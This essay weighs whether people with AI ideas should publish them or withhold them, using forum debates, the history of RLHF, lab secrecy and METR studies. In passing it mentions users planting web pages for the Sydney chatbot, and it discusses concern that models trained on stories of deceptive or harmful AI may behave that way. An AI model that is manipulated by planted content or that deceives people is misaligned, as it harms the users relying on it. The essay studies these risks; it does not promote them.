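A year earlier, in the comments on 307th's essay, the commenter who did not know MIRI's secrets had described a compromise. When he has an idea that people will have to discover anyway while building AGI, he keeps thinking about it but doesn't publish it, and he discusses it freely once somebody else has published it. He found such decisions stressful and never knew whether he had made the right one, but he thought this approach was far better than a blanket rule. 307th replied that frightened people are suspicious of doubtful benefits but find equally doubtful harms plausible.

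Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the critics had made good points but defended part of Leake's case. He distinguished helpful AI, which does what its user wants in the short term, from aligned AI. He argued that many people want to build AGI without making it safe, so a technique that helps developers build whatever they want will also help those people. He added that the market's response matters as well as what individual researchers do, because companies can make billions from more capable AI without paying for the risk they impose on everyone else. On this view, a safety technique that contains no insight into intelligence can still do harm by making AI more profitable.

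### Ten percent against fifty percent

Leake maintained that safety researchers need only reasonably good ideas, not unusually good ones, for silence to be worthwhile. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that he estimated more than ten times as many people work directly on capabilities as on safety. If the two groups are equally able, capabilities would advance less than 10 percent faster even if every safety researcher switched to capabilities full time. If safety researchers instead stopped publishing and this slowed their work by 50 percent, capabilities research would lose only the benefit it had been getting from safety papers, which should be much less than 10 percent.

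For example, suppose that with open publication both alignment and AGI would take ten years. If safety researchers stopped publishing, alignment would take twenty years. AGI would take eleven, even on the extreme assumption that safety researchers had been contributing as much to capabilities as people who work only on capabilities.

The conclusion depends heavily on how much silence slows safety work. Silence helps safety relative to capabilities only if it lengthens the time to AGI by a larger factor than the time to alignment. With exactly ten capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, the break-even points are as follows.

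| How much silence slows safety work | How much each safety researcher's publications must add to capabilities for silence to help |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | More than 10 times what an average capabilities researcher adds |
| 20 percent | More than 2.5 times |
| 5 percent | More than about half |

Greenblatt's 50 percent was a supposition, not based on any measurement. But even if the figure were 5 percent, safety researchers would have to contribute about half as much to capabilities by accident as other people do on purpose.

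Safety researchers might still add substantially to capabilities progress if they were much more productive than capabilities researchers. Chan thought that the average alignment researcher is probably more competent than the average capabilities researcher, but that this probably stops being true at the leading laboratories, where the work matters most. Rare, very large insights don't change the calculation by themselves. If every researcher has the same small chance of finding one, capabilities researchers will still find at least ten for every one found by safety researchers, because they outnumber them at least ten to one. The calculation fails only if safety researchers are much more likely to find such insights and nobody else would have found them soon.

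It also fails if safety work is useless, because slowing that work then does no harm and any delay to AGI is a gain. Another critic of Leake's post replied that a delay is worth having only if useful things happen during it, and that far less useful research would happen if everyone who worries about AI stopped publishing.

Greenblatt's calculation is about the whole profession and is of little use to a newcomer. If hardly anyone reads an unknown person's posts, withholding them doesn't noticeably slow safety or capabilities work, and the main effect is that the newcomer gets no feedback.

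### RLHF and the chatbots

Responding to Greenblatt's calculation, a reader objected that safety research can help capabilities far out of proportion to its size, and gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and developers train a separate "reward model" to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the original model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Safety researchers at OpenAI did much of the early work, and the company later used RLHF to train ChatGPT.

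Paul Christiano, one of those researchers, had defended the work before Leake wrote her post. Christiano (2023) argued in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that researchers need to implement basic solutions before they can make much progress on harder alignment problems or find out where the basic solutions fail. He thought RLHF added little commercially, since training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that others would have developed RLHF once it mattered.

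Christiano also thought that holding it back would have created an "overhang", in which people underestimated what AI could do and progress was more abrupt when they found out. In a footnote, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI, but not the top ten, and had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

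Habryka disagreed with Christiano in the comments. He thought RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft that added about $10 billion to AI investment. Christiano credited ChatGPT's success mainly to a stronger underlying model and a free chat window that anyone could use. After some argument about what to count, he accepted that $10 billion might be 2 to 5 percent of a year's investment. He estimated that AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released, while Habryka estimated something more like eight to sixteen weeks. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, so by his numbers RLHF brought AGI a month or two closer.

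In early 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot known as Sydney, which provided something like a natural experiment on the importance of RLHF. Sydney behaved so erratically that Habryka called it economically unviable. Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took the result as evidence that RLHF mattered a great deal. Others were less sure, because Sydney could search the web and users were deliberately planting pages for it to find. It also repeated itself in ways that some older models without RLHF did not, which suggests that Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

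In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026) took Habryka's side. Ngo worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, and had inside knowledge of how ChatGPT came about. It grew out of WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Several alignment researchers had worked on WebGPT, partly because a model that can look things up might be more honest. A team member described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Ngo also quoted OpenAI's report that its raters preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger. He reads this as a comparison with a GPT-3 that had learned to imitate good answers, which would count directly against Christiano, but the sentence he quotes mentions only GPT-3. The researcher Beth Barnes cautioned that the result probably exaggerates the improvement, because the small model had trained on the raters'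 own preferences.

Ngo's best argument is a reply to the claim that others would have done it anyway. The most likely others were also alignment researchers. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on RLHF with Christiano at OpenAI, led work on the chatbot Sparrow at DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders built a similar assistant as a "laboratory for alignment". Each group could say that another would go ahead without it, but that doesn't excuse the groups collectively. Ngo's argument also weakens Greenblatt's calculation, because safety researchers at three laboratories seem to have affected capabilities far more than one would expect from so few people.

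Greenblatt had already granted that people interested in safety had plausibly shortened timelines substantially, but by doing capabilities research directly rather than through safety work. Another commenter made the same point about GPT-3, which some people who cared about safety helped build because they expected it to be a big advance. This commenter thought the field had persistently made the mistake of preferring clever ideas to spending money on larger models, and that safety researchers sped up progress by correcting it.

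The history of RLHF gives a newcomer little reason to be afraid. Christiano first wrote about it in 2015. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. RLHF became important after well-funded teams had spent years making it work on language models, at companies that could release the result to millions of people. Someone on such a team has good reason to ask, as Leake does, whether their work helps alignment more than capabilities.

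### Other arguments from 2026

Ngo was not confident that speeding up AI had been bad for the world. He objected mainly to how easily researchers had convinced themselves that their work was good for safety, and he concluded that "alignment research" was no longer a useful name for work that deserves support. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which works on supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check, replied that they disagreed vastly with Ngo on some points, but that a more detailed analysis of others could lead them to rethink their career.

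A 2026 post on the EA Forum, a site for people interested in effective altruism, argued that technical safety research could raise the risk in another way. Without regulation, only cautious laboratories adopt the safeguards that researchers recommend, which slows them down and lets reckless laboratories take the lead. The author thought the weakest step was probably the claim that safeguards slow a laboratory down. RLHF is a counter-example, since it made models more useful and all the leading laboratories adopted it. The author proposed spending more on lobbying for rules that bind everyone, which has little to do with whether a person should publish an idea.

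Ngo praised people who had held ideas back, including MIRI and the independent researcher Janus. Ngo said Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting more than a year before it became mainstream and did not publicise it. But anonymous gamers had publicly described the technique in July 2020. A member of ACS, a Prague group that studies the alignment of complex systems, replied to Ngo that nobody gets credit for such restraint. At a retreat in early 2023, the group had discussed giving language models a place to work things out, like a whiteboard, and building software around models to help them act as agents. It wrote nothing about these ideas because it thought they would advance capabilities. The group then had trouble keeping staff and raising money, though its funding has since improved.

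At least part of what ACS withheld was already known, because Nye and colleagues had published their paper on scratchpads in 2021. One commenter guessed that having such an idea is a small part of the work of advancing capabilities. Another replied that this is true because most ideas turn out to be bad, but not for anyone who does have the right ones.

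## One outsider's unpublished idea, and how to judge such ideas

Unlike Gao, Chan and Greenblatt, who judged newcomers' ideas from inside the field, Karl Krueger is a LessWrong member who does not work in AI research. He had an idea for getting existing AI systems to interact with the world in a more humanlike way, without a new architecture, and he asked the site's other members what to do with it. He was reluctant to post it because it might advance capabilities, but he also doubted that he had really come up with such an advance. He expected somebody in the field to tell him, "oh yeah, we tried that, it didn't do anything interesting."

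He listed seven options:

1. Post the idea on LessWrong.
2. Tell a friend who was closer to AI research.
3. Email it to MIRI "with a lot of exclamation marks and caps lock".
4. Ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and do whatever it said.
5. Spend a week or more finding ways to test the idea himself.
6. Do nothing and forget about it.
7. Something else.

One member replied that testing the idea was best in principle but a lot to ask for something so speculative. Krueger could consult a friend if he trusted them to forget anything dangerous, the member said, but the friend would probably help less than he hoped, because nobody knows everything the field has tried and unusual ideas are hard to explain. The member advised him to test the idea if he had the time and energy. Otherwise, he could leave his question up, without the idea, and see whether a trustworthy AI scientist got in touch. If none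 did, he should forget the idea, which the member called a "valid and blameless" default.

Krueger told a friend about the idea and then dropped it. His update does not include the friend's opinion, so other researchers did not learn whether the idea was new or whether it worked, and the next person to think of it will have to start from the same point.

Another member thought this kind of outcome could be perfectly acceptable. People find it hard to feel good about forgetting an idea, the member wrote, because nobody can count the disasters that silence has prevented, and those who prevented them may never know it. For example, perhaps thirty people in the 1980s noticed the same dangerous trick with nuclear or biological weapons, and all kept quiet.

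Withholding a worthless idea leaves the same evidence as withholding one that would have caused a disaster. The imagined example also requires people to be remarkably disciplined about keeping quiet. By the formula Conjecture used for leaks, if thirty people are each 95 percent likely to keep a secret, there is only a 21 percent chance that all of them will.

### How small chances add up

A rough calculation shows what the presumption of harmlessness can and can't do. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose there is a 1 in 5 chance that a newcomer's idea is new. If it is new, there is a 1 in 10 chance that it works, and if it works, a 1 in 10 chance that it matters much. Finally, there is a 1 in 5 chance that anyone able to use it takes it up from an unknown author. The chance that posting it releases a real hazard is then

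1/5 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/5 = 1/2,500.

Someone with those odds can reasonably presume that their idea is harmless. But if a thousand people post ideas like this, the chance that at least one is a real hazard is 1 − (1 − 1/2,500)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 33 percent. This can happen even if all thousand people estimated their own odds correctly, whereas in the unilateralist's curse the trouble comes from whoever most underrates the harm.

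Whether they should all keep quiet depends on how bad a real hazard would be. Posting is worthwhile on average if the benefit of one post exceeds 1/2,500 of the harm from one hazard. Suppose a hazard would bring AGI forward by a day. Each post then brings it forward by 35 seconds on average, and all thousand together by less than ten hours, which seems a small harm compared with the benefit of a thousand people getting feedback. A day may even be an overestimate for a forum post, since Christiano guessed that several years of his work at OpenAI had brought AGI forward by only a few days.

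If a single idea could decide whether humanity survives, though, ordinary feedback is worth far less than 1/2,500 of the harm, and even a small chance of that harm is reason enough not to post. People can therefore agree on all four probabilities and still disagree about posting. But anyone who counts the tiny chance that a post causes a catastrophe should also count the tiny chance that it prevents one, since it might help alignment or draw replies that turn its author into a useful researcher.

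The result also depends heavily on the guesses. Doubling all four probabilities raises the risk per post to 1 in 156, which makes at least one hazard in a thousand posts almost certain. Halving them lowers the risk per post to 1 in 40,000 and the chance of any hazard in a thousand posts to about 2.5 percent. Evidence about a particular idea is therefore much more useful than a general estimate.

### Withdrawing and waiting

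307th's October 2023 essay, *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried*, criticizes "individual withdrawal", in which people who worry about AI avoid working on it, or avoid publishing, for fear of shortening timelines. Unlike a government ban, which slows everyone it covers, individual withdrawal removes only the people who care about the danger. 307th argued that AI companies would then employ fewer people who take the risk seriously, and hire fewer alignment researchers. Governments would also hear fewer warnings from people who had built the technology, whose warnings they are most likely to believe.

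Most of this concerns careers, and Krueger had no laboratory job to give up. But one of 307th's arguments also applies to ideas. People can't build an aligned general intelligence without learning how to build a general intelligence, so promising alignment work will have implications for capabilities. Someone who avoids every idea with such implications will avoid the most promising ones.

In the comments, 307th offered a psychological explanation for withdrawal. People fear making the risk worse more than they look forward to reducing it, and they feel much more responsible for what they do than for what they leave undone. Fear then skews their estimates towards harm. The advice Krueger got fits the point about responsibility, since forgetting an idea was "blameless" and needed no further defence.

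307th had no data on how common these biases are, and other explanations are possible. Steven Byrnes, the alignment researcher who had objected to Millidge's test, suggested that some people may be following a principle like "first, do no harm". Enthusiastic people, who are the most likely to post, are prone to the opposite error.

307th thought most people would do more good if they stopped considering timelines and asked only how to reduce the risk from AI. Byrnes called this "a really bad plan". He wanted people to judge case by case, because some actions shorten timelines very slightly in return for a large gain in safety, while others shorten them a lot for almost no gain, and nobody can tell which is which without considering timelines.

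Byrnes was also the commenter who kept quiet about ideas that others were bound to find and publish. He considered this silence "a clear win" because he could do the research that depended on those ideas once they were public.

The rule suits a professional better than a newcomer. Byrnes can develop an idea by himself for years and will probably notice when someone else publishes it. A newcomer's idea is more likely to be wrong, and waiting doesn't reveal the mistake. The rule also assumes that others will publish the idea, and the more certain that is, the less silence achieves. If they are sure to publish within a month, silence delays the idea by a month at most.

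### Ways to ask in private

Telling a trusted reader, as Krueger did, gives up less than posting the idea or forgetting it. It requires no institution, but many newcomers don't know anyone suitable. Organisations can do more. Conjecture had a system of secret, private and public projects, but only for its staff and the people they let in. A forum could offer something similar by letting authors choose who sees a post and recording who opens it. But when Leake called for private sharing in 2024, she wrote that there was no infrastructure for it.

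The companies that build the most advanced AI have their own channel for sharing information, but it serves companies and is no help to someone like Krueger. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, a LessWrong post about unpublished work at AI laboratories, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement in March 2025 through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances. A commenter asked how many staff the forum had, what its budget was and what its workshops had achieved.

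People working on biosecurity, the prevention of engineered and natural pandemics, have a similar problem. Senior people disagree about what counts as an infohazard, and newcomers have trouble learning the rules because the examples may be dangerous. A post on the EA Forum therefore proposed an infohazard hotline that newcomers could text to ask a trusted person whether something was dangerous and where, if anywhere, they could discuss it. The post also proposed a written manual and a forum with restricted access.

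The hotline was only a proposal, and it was for biosecurity. An AI version would suit Krueger well, since he mainly needed someone to tell him "we tried that". It would also face Millidge's objection that a small trusted group soon has more requests than it can handle. According to the biosecurity post, such people's time was already scarce.

Private sharing also works only if the listener keeps the secret, even after deciding that the idea is silly. In *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models*, Thane Ruthenis proposed that listeners keep such secrets whether or not they believe in the danger. Alignment researchers have very different views of where the danger lies, and nobody knows whose view is right. If each of them repeats whatever seems harmless on their own view, someone will eventually repeat information that really is dangerous, unless people stop confiding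 in anyone who disagrees with them.

A stranger could abuse such a rule by announcing that birds are an exfohazard, which would oblige the listener never to mention them again. So Ruthenis added an exception for anyone who already knew the information or later discovers it independently. With this exception, hearing a secret makes a person no more likely to spread it than before. After some confusion in the comments about whose opinion counts, one participant restated the rule as a time limit, under which listeners must not share information before the date they would otherwise have learned it.

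Ruthenis acknowledged that the exception has a weakness, because a half-remembered secret can steer a researcher towards a discovery that then feels independent. Another commenter thought the whole rule was just ordinary good manners about secrets. Ruthenis replied that people treat a personal secret as belonging to the person who told it, but may feel entitled to overrule a claim that something is objectively dangerous.

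The rule makes it safer to ask for feedback, but the feedback stays private. If Krueger's friend had already seen the idea, the friend could have said so publicly. But if the idea was new to the friend and had an obvious flaw, the friend would have had to keep the flaw secret too, so the next newcomer could not learn from it.

### More secrecy at the laboratories

Outsiders now have a harder time finding out whether an idea is new. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites a *Financial Times* report from April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required researchers to convince several colleagues before publishing. Strauss, Moure and colleagues also describe companies as increasingly keeping findings internal in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). They compared papers from five AI companies and six American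 universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Google DeepMind's papers on generative AI had more citations than those of the top four universities combined, so outsiders lose a great deal when it publishes less.

Gao said that OpenAI publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk, though a former colleague, Steven Adler, said he met resistance when he tried to publish such work. Some results also stay internal only because writing a paper takes time.

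The clearest recent example comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the confidential details could help other developers move faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones. Outsiders can test their ideas only on the public models.

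This strengthens Chan's point that newcomers overrate their ideas because they can't see frontier research. But it also makes it less reassuring that an idea is "already known". If only one laboratory knows it, an outsider who rediscovers and publishes it could help all the others. Anthropic's redactions make sense only if such differences between laboratories matter.

Secrecy is also a problem for Byrnes's rule, which was to wait until somebody published the idea, though he was not writing about this situation. If a laboratory discovers the idea and tells nobody, he could still be waiting after it is in use, and safety researchers would have lost the chance to discuss it, with no benefit in return.

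### Cheaper experiments

Ideas have become easier to test, even though the frontier is harder to see. An AI assistant can search the literature for earlier versions of an idea, which removes some of the tedium that Millidge said kept people from looking. AI agents can also write and run experiments. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. The week of work that seemed too much to ask of Krueger might now take much less of his time.

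METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study with a task very similar to the ideas people worry about. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The study compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how a newcomer would do with or without one, but it suggests that the time needed to try out a training trick is falling quickly.

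Agents are less useful for judging whether an idea is important. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Krueger's fourth option, asking Claude and obeying, therefore looks better for finding out whether somebody has tried an idea than for deciding whether to publish it.

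None of these METR publications discusses what a newcomer should do with a secret idea, so what follows is inference. Most obviously, "I can't tell whether it works" has become a weaker excuse for either posting or hiding an idea. Most ideas will presumably fail a search or a small experiment. Newcomers can then safely publish the failures, which would help fill the gaps in the literature that Millidge complained about.

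The few ideas that pass deserve more caution than before. In the illustrative calculation, suppose a thorough search finds no earlier version of the idea, which raises the chance that it is new from 1 in 5 to 1 in 2. A successful small experiment raises the chance that it works at scale from 1 in 10 to 1 in 2, and having results raises the chance that somebody adopts it from 1 in 5 to 1 in 2. The risk is now 1 in 80, about thirty times the earlier figure. The author has also come closer to meeting Millidge's four-part test and, by Chan's standard, has deliberately done capabilities research.

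Easier experiments may also get newcomers' ideas more attention. Byrnes and Gao were reassuring partly because researchers hear too many ideas to try them all. If laboratories can have agents try obscure proposals in bulk, an unknown author's idea no longer needs a famous supporter. If the chance of uptake in the original calculation rises from 1 in 5 to 4 in 5 and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 1 in 625 per post and about 80 percent over a thousand posts. There is no evidence yet that laboratories search forums this way, but the argument that nobody listens to newcomers depends on laboratories not doing so.

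Easy testing probably also helps capabilities more than alignment, because alignment ideas are harder to check by measurement, as Chan pointed out. Newcomers with alignment ideas still need human critics, so they stand to lose the most by keeping quiet.

### Posts as training data

Some people have a newer worry that AI systems will learn from the posts themselves. Developers train language models on text from the internet, including discussions of how AI might deceive or harm people. The alignment researcher Alex Turner coined the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the possibility that a model trained on claims that AIs behave badly will come to behave that way. Even a familiar story about a treacherous AI could contribute, because this hazard doesn't depend on whether an idea is new or would help an engineer.

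One LessWrong member asked whether to censor scenarios of AI catastrophe in case a future system picked up ideas from them, but suspected it was arrogant to think a system powerful enough to destroy humanity would need the help. A commenter agreed that AI was unlikely to become more dangerous by reading clever human ideas, and recommended sharing ideas that had a possible benefit and no obvious large drawback.

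Turner's concern is harder to dismiss this way because it is about the habits a model picks up in training, which don't depend on any one idea being clever. But he doesn't want pessimists to stop sharing their opinions. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes him doubting that self-censorship would make a difference among "the trillions of other tokens in the training corpus" (tokens are the fragments of text that models learn from). Developers can instead filter such material out before training, which doesn't require thousands of people to keep quiet.
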